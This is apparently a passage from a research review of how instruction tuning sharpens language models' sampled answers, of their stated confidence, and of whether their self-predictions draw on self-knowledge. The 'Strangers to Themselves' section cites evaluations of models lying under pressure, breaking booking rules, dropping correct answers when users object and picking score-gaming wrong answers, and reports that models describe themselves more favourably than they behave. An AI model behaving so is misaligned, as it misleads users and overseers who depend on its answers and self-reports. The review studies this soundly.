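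GPT-4o did little better when the prompt simply asked for something random. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and 85 of the 100 numbers never appeared. For a number from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it avoided that number but chose 37 in 52% of calls.

The researchers then tried ten prompts on five of the tasks: a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, an even choice among five numbers, the choice between 1 and 5, and an uneven choice among five options. The table shows the mean total variation distance (TV) from the target distribution.

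| What the prompt asked for or added | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| One answer, with no help | 0.52 |
| One answer, after naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| One answer, after describing the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| One answer, after 20 shuffled examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| One answer, after an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| One answer, using a written procedure with a random number | 0.48 |
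| One answer, after reporting how often the model had given each answer | 0.47 |
| One answer, after silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probability of every answer | 0.03 |

The stated probabilities were even closer to the target than 0.03. The researchers scored them by drawing 200 answers from each stated distribution with a random number generator. By our calculation, random sampling alone would put these draws about 0.04 from the target on average, even if the stated distribution were exactly right.

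The lists of 20 were also descriptions of the distribution rather than random draws from it. GPT-4o put the answers in nearly the same order each time, and its coin tosses alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the model again favored one answer, with a TV of 0.45 for the coin. The coin's TV fell to 0 for lists of two, since the model could write one of each.

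The written procedure shows why instructions alone don't help. For the 70/30 task, the model had to write a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the procedure always led to A.

A higher temperature can't fix this either. The network gives each possible token a score, and the difference between two scores determines how much more likely one token is than the other. In the 70/30 task, the score for A was 14.75 higher than the score for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely. Sampling divides this difference by the temperature, so reaching 70/30 would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's limit is 2, and at that setting B would appear about once in 1,600 runs. Without the instruction to randomize, the difference was only 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the distribution sharper.

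Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. Jang and colleagues ran the five tasks on five other tuned models, whose mean TV ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B, but their lists of 20 were never more than 0.05 from the target. The models differed more when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Uniform sampling would give about 87 different numbers.

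### The same tasks before and after tuning

To test whether tuning causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three tuned models with their base models, using the same five tasks and 200 calls per task. The table shows the mean TV from the target and the figures from an earlier version of the paper.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base (earlier version) | Tuned (earlier version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
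| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The exact size of the gap between base and tuned models is uncertain because it differs between versions, but the tuned models are further from the target throughout. In the earlier version, this was true in all 15 combinations of model and task. On the 70/30 task, the base Llama model had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.06 from the target, so it chose A in either 64% or 76% of calls. All three tuned models had a TV of 0.30, which is what a model gets by always answering A.

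Base models are still far from perfect samplers, since their mean TV of 0.20 is about five times what chance alone would produce with 200 calls.

Three further tests help to separate instruction tuning from other explanations. The first used OLMo 2 7B, whose developer has released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The model learned first from example responses, then from preferences and finally from rewards for verifiably correct answers, and its mean TV rose at every stage. Each stage builds on the previous one, so this doesn't show what any of them would do alone. But rewards can't be the only cause, because TV already rose from about 0.24 to 0.32 in the first stage. The Mistral result also suggests this, since public descriptions of that model mention learning from example responses but not from human feedback.

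The second test used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a version of the Qwen base model further trained on code instead of instructions. Jang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that instruction training causes the effect, rather than additional training in general.

The third test controlled for a difference in prompts in the main comparison. There, the base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow instructions without them, while the tuned models received the question as an ordinary chat message. In the third test, the researchers used the example format for both and varied only the parameters. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's and added different shares of the difference to the base model. A share of 0% gives the base model, 100% gives the tuned model, and 125% goes further in the same direction than the actual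 tuning did. They also measured the probability of each model's most likely answer.

| Share of the tuning added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: mean TV | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5: probability of top answer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 (first stage): mean TV | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
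| OLMo 2 (first stage): probability of top answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The prompt format matters for Qwen. Its tuned version had a TV of 0.46 with the examples and 0.54 with the chat format, so the format accounts for roughly a quarter of the original difference between the base and tuned models, and the rest comes from the network itself. For OLMo, the two formats gave nearly the same result.

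The two models seem to go wrong in different ways. A model that matched all five targets would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. Tuned Qwen averages 0.85, so it puts far too much probability on its top answer. OLMo averages 0.48 after the first stage, close to the targets' average, so its errors must come largely from giving answers in the wrong proportions.

Tuning had little effect on how closely Llama 3.1's lists matched the target. Lists of 20 answers had a mean total variation (TV) distance from the target of 0.08 for the base version and 0.06 for the tuned version. By the triangle inequality, these figures and the sampling results put the mean gap between a model's lists and its separate answers between 0.11 and 0.27 for the base model and between 0.28 and 0.40 for the tuned one. Tuning therefore widened the gap, almost entirely by changing the sampled answers.

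### Does the model only repeat the prompt?

A model could accurately describe a prescribed 70/30 split by copying the two numbers from the prompt, in which case the description shows very little about what the model knows.

Jang and colleagues correctly reply that the model can't have memorized these distributions from its training data, since they are arbitrary, but it could still have copied them from the prompt. The survey experiment is a better reply, because its prompts contained no percentages and GPT-4o still described the polls about twice as accurately as it sampled answers to them. Across the survey questions, its description errors were also practically uncorrelated with its sampling errors, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the poor sampling.

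I think this answers the objection for tuned models but not for the comparison with base models, because the survey experiment included only tuned models. The evidence that tuning leaves descriptions intact therefore comes from tasks with prescribed targets, where a model may be able to give the right description just by copying the target.

The mismatch is real even if the models copied their stated probabilities from the prompt. The prompts for single answers contained the same numbers, and the tuned models still didn't follow them. An agent that has to randomize its choices fails in the same way whether it described the target from knowledge or copied it from the prompt.

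### Why does tuning sharpen the answers?

The effect also appears when the prompt doesn't prescribe probabilities. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and computed the probability of every possible reply from the token probabilities, which avoids sampling error. The study compared 15 base models with their tuned versions and made sure that both had to begin their replies with the number. The tuned version was further from an even spread in all 15 pairs. With numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B answered 17 practically every time, and its total variation distance (TV) from an even spread was 0.966, compared with 0.135 for the base model and a maximum of 0.967.

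Ansari also found that tuning doesn't give models a common favorite number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The tuned models did share a tendency to avoid certain numbers. They almost never chose the first or last number in the range, which base models already chose less often than others. They also rarely chose multiples of 10, although base models chose these about as often as chance would predict. By contrast, multiples of 5 dominate models' confidence ratings, so a general preference for round numbers can't fully explain those ratings.

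The sampling settings contributed little to the uneven spread. At a temperature of 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 typically added 0.035 to the total variation distance.

An older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), found similar sharpening in ordinary text when it compared base models with versions trained on human preferences. When the preference-trained models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Their top probabilities were not similarly high on text written by people. Li and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to predict its own next steps to write a long, coherent reply, which would mean losing some variety. In support, they found that, on average, a quarter of the replies to a given prompt shared a phrase about a sentence long.

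Wagner and Abend, as we saw, attribute the sharpening to training that scores single answers. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, adds a mechanism that doesn't depend on which answer is best:

1. The network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns these into a score for each possible next token.
2. During training with rewards, the model samples an answer. If the reward is positive, training raises the scores of the tokens in that answer.
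3. Different texts often have similar features. In two small models, the average similarity was 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 means that the features point in exactly the same direction. Raising a token's score after one text therefore tends to raise it after others too.
4. The model samples its favorite tokens most often, so they receive most of these increases and become even more likely.

The mathematical result covers only one of two parts of each training update, and it assumes that features never point in opposite directions. It also applies only to training with rewards, so it can't explain why OLMo moved away from the targets while learning from example responses. Imitation could have this effect if the people or models that wrote the examples usually gave one conventional answer, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

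### Does tuning also change stated confidence?

Training on human preferences can raise stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked two pairs of models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In each pair, one model had been tuned only on example responses, and the other had also been tuned on preferences. The models tuned only on examples used a wide range of ratings, while those also tuned on preferences mostly gave high ones. None of the four was a base model, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference training from the rest of tuning.

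Leng and colleagues traced the change to the *reward model*, a separate network that scores replies during training. They made two copies of each answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher rating a better score, even when the answer was bad. A language model trained on such scores learns to express high confidence.

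A reward model can be adjusted to reward high ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. On school math problems, training Llama 3 8B this way reduced its calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions, measuring both stated confidence and the spread of the answers. They computed the probability of each option and took the most likely one as the model's answer. Then they showed the model this answer and asked it for the probability that the answer was correct.

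In all nine combinations, tuning raised stated confidence and made the answer distribution sharper. On average, stated confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and the normalized entropy of the answer probabilities fell from 0.41 to 0.21. Accuracy changed much less in most cases.

Both sides moved, so the next table compares their sizes on the MMLU exam questions to show what happened to the gap. We calculated the ranges for the probability of the chosen answer from the paper's accuracy, calibration error and entropy figures. The average probability can't differ from the share of correct answers by more than the calibration error, and it must be high when entropy is low.

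| Model | Correct answers | Probability of chosen answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 71.8% | 67–77% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 71.7% | 86–93% | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 59.6% | 58–61% | 84.9% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 59.7% | 67–82% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.1% | 63–65% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 68.4% | 62–75% | 91.8% |

Qwen, Mistral and Llama don't support a general rule about whether instruction tuning brings a model's stated confidence closer to how often it would give the answer. Qwen's stated confidence was below the probability of its answer before tuning and further below it afterward. Mistral's was above it both times, but probably by less after tuning. Llama's went from about 16 points below to at least 17 points above.

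Tuning made the answer probabilities less well calibrated to correctness in all nine cases, but it made stated confidence better calibrated in six. The improvement may be due more to the base models' poor ratings than to any skill that tuning added. The experiment forced the models to reply with a number, so every base model produced a rating whether or not it could judge its answer. On MMLU, the base version of Qwen had an average confidence only 12 points below its accuracy but a calibration error of 41 points, so some of its ratings must have been far too low and others far too high.

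### Does stated confidence follow the token probabilities?

A model's stated confidence could be too high on average and still rise and fall with the probability of its answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the two move together in 30 base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight sets of questions with fixed options, they compared each model's confidence rating from 0 to 10 with the token probability of the option it chose.

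They first averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt. Across these averages, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and practically zero for tuned ones. These correlations only show whether combinations with higher average probabilities also have higher average ratings, so they don't establish that tuning breaks the link. A tuned model could still give higher ratings to the particular answers it is more likely to repeat.

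For individual questions, the correlation was weak in both groups, at 0.12 for base models and 0.17 for tuned ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The evidence therefore doesn't show that tuning makes models' stated probabilities match their token probabilities less closely.

The correlation is weak in tuned models partly because tuning leaves little variation in either measure. If nearly every answer has a token probability close to 1 and nearly every rating is 9 or 10, the two can't be strongly correlated. Larger base models used a wider range of ratings and had higher correlations than smaller ones. Larger tuned models showed no such improvement, because their token probabilities were even closer to 1.

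The two groups also received different prompts. Zhang and colleagues showed the base models two worked examples with confidence ratings, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, so that they would reply in the right format. Tuned models received instructions instead, in some cases with a sample rating of 2. Very high sample ratings raised the models' own ratings, and identical sample ratings made the models' ratings less varied. Some of the difference in average confidence between base and tuned models may therefore come from the examples.

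This could also explain why the studies conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than base models', with an average error of 29 points compared with 19. Proskurina and colleagues found an improvement in most cases, but they gave the base models no sample ratings.

Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies per question on two sets of questions with open-ended answers and measured how much the replies varied in meaning. The tuned models' ratings usually followed the consistency of their replies more closely than the base models' did. This test comes closer to comparing ratings with sampling frequencies, although five replies allow only a rough measure.

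Stated confidence can also change while the answer probabilities stay nearly the same. In the same study, asking for a confidence rating had little effect on the token probabilities. But the ratings rose, and followed the token probabilities less closely, when the prompt began with praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

### Differences among tuned models

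*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) divides tuned models into two types by how they write a long list of numbers with prescribed frequencies. In one task, the number 2 should make up 70% of the list, and 1, 3 and 4 should make up 10% each.

A *D-model* (for "deterministic") gives nearly all the probability to one number at each position in the list. That number changes between positions, so the finished list can still contain a reasonable mix. An *E-model* (for "exploratory") has token probabilities closer to the prescribed ones at each position, and random sampling produces the mix. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3 were D-models, while Mistral Small, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were E-models.

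D-models and E-models produced lists of similar accuracy. Converted to total variation distance (TV), the lists' average distance from the 70% target was 0.23 for D-models and 0.16 for E-models. On a flatter target with nine numbers, the distances were 0.11 and 0.14. The token probabilities at each position differed much more, with an average TV from the flatter target of 0.78 for D-models and 0.43 for E-models. Even the E-models' token probabilities were more concentrated than the target. Raising the temperature flattened them more than it flattened those of the D-models.

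Gu and colleagues tested whether D-models keep a running count and favor whichever number has appeared too rarely. They found almost no correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability, so it remains unclear how these models produce a reasonable mix of numbers.

The classification poorly predicts what happens in separate runs. GPT-4o is an E-model when it writes a list, but it gave the same answer on every independent call in Jang and colleagues' 70/30 task. Gu and colleagues tested no base models, so their study can't show whether the two types exist before tuning or result from it.

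We also don't know whether tuning affects larger models in the same way. Most of the matched pairs in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, because developers rarely release base versions of their largest models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that, in stories that began with "Once upon a time", tuned models produced less varied content than their base models, and larger tuned models were generally less varied than smaller ones. If sampled answers follow the same pattern, the small pairs understate the effect of tuning on larger models. But GPT-5.4 spread its random numbers far more widely than GPT-4o, so newer models don't necessarily concentrate their answers more. Without the base versions of these two models, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from tuning.

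## Does a model's statement draw on knowledge of itself?

Suppose a model forecasts that it would answer 7 in about 70 of 100 runs when we ask it for a random digit, and it then does. The forecast is correct, but the model may have made it without drawing on knowledge of itself. If its training text mentioned that language models favor 7, it could have repeated that, and a different model could have made the same forecast.

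If a model's predictions about itself draw on its own workings, they should match its behavior more closely than another model's predictions do, and more closely than its own answer to the same question about AI systems in general. Researchers have found this advantage on short tasks after special training, but not when models describe their behavior broadly without that training.

### Training a model to predict itself

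Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model predicts itself better than a second model that has learned from the same examples. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target and GPT-4o as its rival, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Give Llama a short task, such as continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with another country, and record its answer at a temperature of 0. Suppose it answers "Togo".
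2. Turn the task into a question about that answer, such as what its second character would be. The right reply is "o".
3. Train Llama on 30,000 such questions with the right replies, using six sets of tasks.
4. Train GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's answers.
5. Ask both models about Llama's answers to six other sets of tasks, without letting them reason in writing first.

The questions ask for a property of the answer because a model could otherwise ignore the word "suppose" and just do the task.

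| Target | Self-prediction before training | Self-prediction after training | Prediction by the other model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply to each type of question. After training, each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Because both models had this advantage, a difference in general ability can't explain it. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples wouldn't have closed the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point.

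In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered, but the new training included no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its answer had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35% of the time and the old one 22%. A model that had memorized facts about its earlier behavior should have kept predicting the old answers.

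They suggest that the models use *self-simulation*, in which part of the network works out the answer it would give ("Togo") and a later part extracts the property asked about ("o"). This would explain why, even after training, the models couldn't predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A network probably can't work out a whole story before it writes the first word.

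The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user challenged it, which is a question about character. Llama learned to predict this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did slightly better, at 76.5%.

### Do the predictions spread out like the answers?

The predictions so far concerned only the most likely answer. Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions vary in the same proportions as its answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of runs, so if the model's predictions of that character match its answers, about 70% of them should be "a".

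Researchers ran each of 1,000 prompts 20 times at a temperature of 1, both as an ordinary task and as a question about the model's answer. For Llama on the animal task, the two sets of frequencies differed by an average of 23.0 percentage points without training and 8.7 after training to predict its own behavior. Training on another model's behavior reduced the difference only to 21.3. The match extended to the second and third most likely answers. Llama's match was weaker on other properties, while GPT-4o's was good on several.

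This is surprising because the training replies were generated at temperature 0, so they showed the model which answer was most likely, but not by how much. If the model works out its answer internally before predicting it, the uncertainty in that answer could carry over to the prediction.

A model's predictions could match its answer rates partly because it can't tell which of two nearly tied answers it gives more often. If it would answer "cat" in 55% of runs and "dog" in 45%, this uncertainty might make its predictions split almost evenly, and they would look well matched to those rates.

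The model also never writes a probability in this test. It predicts one character at a time, and the researchers count these predictions and compare one sampled distribution with another. A model could therefore pass without being able to write "70%" when asked how often its answer would have "a" as its second character.

### Forecasting a choice before reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did use probabilities, and they gave their models no special training. In one task, a model is given an ethical dilemma with two options, A and B. It reasons in writing and then gives a probability for each option, and the researchers average these over ten runs. In separate runs, the model predicts, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. The researchers also collect the probabilities it gives when it has to respond to the dilemma immediately.

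GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer than its immediate responses to the probabilities it stated later. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behavior before it reasons. But the experiment compares one statement with another and doesn't count how often the model chooses A, so a model could forecast its later statement perfectly even if both differed from how often it actually chose A.

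The forecasts may also have been closer only because they were less extreme. The researchers measured closeness with *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to an option whose later probability is substantial. If the model's later probabilities are 60/40, an immediate response of 98/2 has a divergence of about 0.90 from them, while a forecast of 50/50 has one of about 0.02. A model that always forecast 50/50 would therefore score well on such dilemmas without using any knowledge of its later views.

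The researchers' results from a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, fit this explanation. Asking for a forecast made the model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which the researchers think led to a more careful analysis. That could improve the response without any self-knowledge.

They also compared self-predictions with other models' predictions on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of a reply and identifying which version of a question had produced a reply. On average, the self-predictions were more accurate, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The other models had not been trained on the target model's behavior, so this is an easier test than the test of GPT-4o in *Looking Inward*.

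### Would a near-identical model do just as well?

A model might predict itself best simply because other models are so different from it, just as someone might guess a sister's restaurant order better than a stranger's by assuming that she likes the same food.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models' answers about grammar draw on their own probabilities. They used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep", they computed how much more probable each model made one sentence than the other. Then they asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favored each reply. If the replies draw on a model's own probabilities, they should match those better than they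 match a near-identical model's.

The correlation between a model's judgments and its own sentence probabilities was never above 0.25, and it was no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a nearly identical model. After adjustment for how similar the models were, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment had the same result. It asked models which of two words better continued a text, using Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

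These findings show that a model's judgments about language can differ from its token probabilities, even in very large models. They are weaker evidence about self-prediction, because the researchers asked which sentence was better English rather than which one the model would be more likely to write, so even a model with excellent self-knowledge would have no reason to use it in its answer.

Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that *Looking Inward* didn't control for similarity between models. The same objection applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). In that study, a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. In both studies, a very similar model might have done as well as the model itself.

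*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. But it doesn't consider the results evidence that a model examines its own processing. I find this persuasive, though whether a model examines its own processing matters less for stated probabilities than it may seem. If a nearly identical model could make the same forecast by running nearly the same computation, the forecast would still be about what this network does and not about AI systems in general.

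### Predicting behavior across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' self-predictions with that more general knowledge. They used nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of giving up correct answers, each condition is an exam subject, and its rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model gives up.

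Each model predicted its rate in every condition by answering questions such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" The table shows the average correlations between the predicted and measured rates for nine models, three of which were tested both with and without reasoning.

| What the prompt contains | The model's prediction about itself | Its prediction about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
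|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Including the exact items improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. Other models' predictions about themselves tracked the target model's behavior better than its own predictions did. The target's self-predictions also fitted other models' behavior nearly as well (0.25) as its own (0.27). The best predictor was the average of the other models' measured rates, not their predictions, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the target's measured rates.

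A record of past behavior also helped models predict their own behavior, but no more than it would help an outsider. When the prompt included a model's measured rates from other conditions, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of the same behavior from the same record had a correlation of 0.28. The most capable models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small one.

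Correlation measures only whether the model gives higher predictions for conditions with higher rates, so it ignores errors that affect all conditions equally. The average error is closer to the measures used for stated distributions, and it equals the average total variation distance when a behavior either occurs or doesn't. Self-predictions missed the measured rate by an average of 25 percentage points with a description and 23 points with the exact items. Predictions about AI agents in general had slightly larger errors of 27 and 24 points.

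### How good could a prediction have been?

A low correlation could mean that the model doesn't know its own behavior or that the measurements are too noisy to predict. If a model gives up half of its correct answers in a subject and the test has 20 questions, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points. Even a perfect forecast of the true rates wouldn't correlate perfectly with such measurements.

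Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation a perfect forecast would get. They take the measured rates, simulate two new measurements of each with the same number of samples, and correlate the two sets. They repeat this 300 times, average the correlations and take the square root, because a perfect forecast has no noise of its own. An average correlation of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.80. They exclude cases where the average correlation is below 0.5.

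With the exact items, self-predictions typically reached 27% of the ceiling. The true share may be somewhat higher because the ceilings are too high. The simulation starts from rates that already contain chance variation and treats that variation as real.

A model also can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. To estimate how much of the variation is specific to one model, the researchers divide the correlation between that model's rates and the other models' average by the noise ceiling, square the result and subtract it from 1. This share was about 4% for exam accuracy, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects. It was about 97% for the airline rules, but there were only seven conditions to predict, and the prompt showed only the start of a long interaction.

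The fairest test may be the evaluation of how an applicant's age, race and sex affect a model's decisions on loans, jobs and parole. It had 33 conditions, with a single reply for each decision, and about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model. Predictions about the model itself and predictions about AI agents in general both had correlations of 0.26.

The self-predictions may still contain a little information about the particular model. With the exact items, they still correlated with behavior (0.12) after the researchers removed what the other models' average could predict. But the same result could come from a good general understanding of the items, if the other models happened not to share that understanding.

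### Why do models describe themselves so favorably?

On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. In a further test with six models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed to AI agents in general. Asking "In how many would you" tends to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while asking about AI agents tends to produce an estimate of frequency, which is what a forecast requires.

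The favorable shift doesn't always make the prediction worse. On a test of whether models pick a wrong answer that earns a higher score, predictions from a description were 2 points too low for the model itself and 31 points too high for AI agents in general. This is why asking about AI agents in general gives less bias overall but not a smaller average error.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, found a similar tendency in 24 models, which "claimed" 77.5% altruism and "showed" 65.6%. For 18 of them, the claimed figure was more than 5 points higher than the shown one. But the two percentages measure different things. The 65.6% is the share of altruistic choices in 17 dilemmas, such as whether a friend should keep $100 or donate it. The 77.5% is how strongly the models agreed with 15 statements, on average 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converted to a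 percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6.

The 77.5% figure is converted from self-ratings on a 7-point scale, and no model forecast that it would choose altruistically that often. Under this conversion, a model that chose the altruistic option in 65.6% of the dilemmas would count as accurate only if it rated itself 4.9 out of 7, but nothing in the scale implies that the two numbers correspond. The models were also giving advice to a friend, so their answers don't show what they would do themselves. The 12-point gap therefore isn't an error in a stated probability, though the study does support the idea that models describe themselves favorably.

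### Can training add the missing knowledge?

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own behavior. Each prompt showed a group of similar yes/no questions and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "Yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. The researchers then used kinds of questions that weren't in the training to test whether each model could predict how strongly it tended to answer "Yes" regardless of what the question asked. The correlation between prediction and behavior rose for all four models, for example from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B.

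But the training also changed the behavior, because the same parameters produce both the predictions and the answers. Llama's tendency to answer "Yes" shifted by 27 points on average, and Qwen2.5 72B's by 12. Training can therefore teach a model to describe how it behaved before training. Qwen's predictions fitted its behavior before training (0.95) better than its behavior afterward (0.85). Researchers have to measure the behavior again after training, and training on the new measurements could shift it again.

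It is unclear how serious this problem is. The paper states that the trained Llama also partly describes its old behavior, but in the paper's table, the model's predictions correlate more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). The other two models' predictions fitted their old and new behavior equally well, but their behavior had shifted by only 4 to 5 points.

The training also had little effect on the nine original evaluations. It improved the models' predictions about how an applicant's age, race and sex affect their decisions, but not their predictions about exam accuracy or giving up correct answers.

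When the same study repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, the models again got better at predicting properties of their next reply. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and Qwen3 30B's rose from 34% to 70%. But their predictions of how often they would do something across many situations hardly improved, with Llama's average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason, which they haven't tested. When a network reads a prompt, it computes what it needs for its next reply, so training only has to connect the prediction to what the network has already computed. But its rate of some behavior across hundreds of situations isn't present in the network while it reads any one of them, so training can only teach it that rate as a separate fact.

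### Where do the two sides disagree?

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Training on single, short replies produces accurate self-predictions, and even the most skeptical study reproduced this result. Without such training, models' descriptions of their behavior across many situations are not clearly more accurate than predictions based on general knowledge of AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work, similarly concludes that models can have special access to their own workings on certain tasks, but not universally or reliably.

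The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of a system that outsiders lack. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest standard, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They argue that a person who reads a thermometer to learn whether they have a fever isn't introspecting, because anyone else could read it too.

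| Study | What the model has to beat | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A different model trained on the same examples | Yes for short replies, no for reactions to a challenge |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | A near-identical model | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Its own answer about AI agents in general, and other models' answers | No |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Another model that sees the same text | No |

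*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies the strict standard to several kinds of test. A very simple statistical model, given only the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the network processes them, did as well as the language model did when tested on itself. The paper also argues that self-simulation isn't real introspection, because the language model only produces its answer internally and reads off a property of it.

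That objection matters for whether a model is aware of its own states. Self-simulation would be good enough for a user who wants an accurate probability, because it links the forecast to what the network would do. General knowledge of AI systems can't provide that link.

Comparing models can't fully settle where a forecast comes from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the network to see whether it uses the same computation to make a decision and to report on it. If it does, the report draws on the model's own workings, even when an outsider could have guessed the answer.

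### In how many of 100 runs would you give this answer?

No one appears to have published an experiment that asks a model this question and then counts its answers. *Strangers to Themselves* used a similar question, "out of 100 situations like this", but it concerns 100 different situations. When the prompt contained an exact test item, the model predicted its outcome on that item, but the researchers averaged 20 such predictions before comparing them with its behavior. *Looking Inward* repeated the same prompt 20 times but never asked for a number. The *SelfReflect* prompts didn't mention repeated runs.

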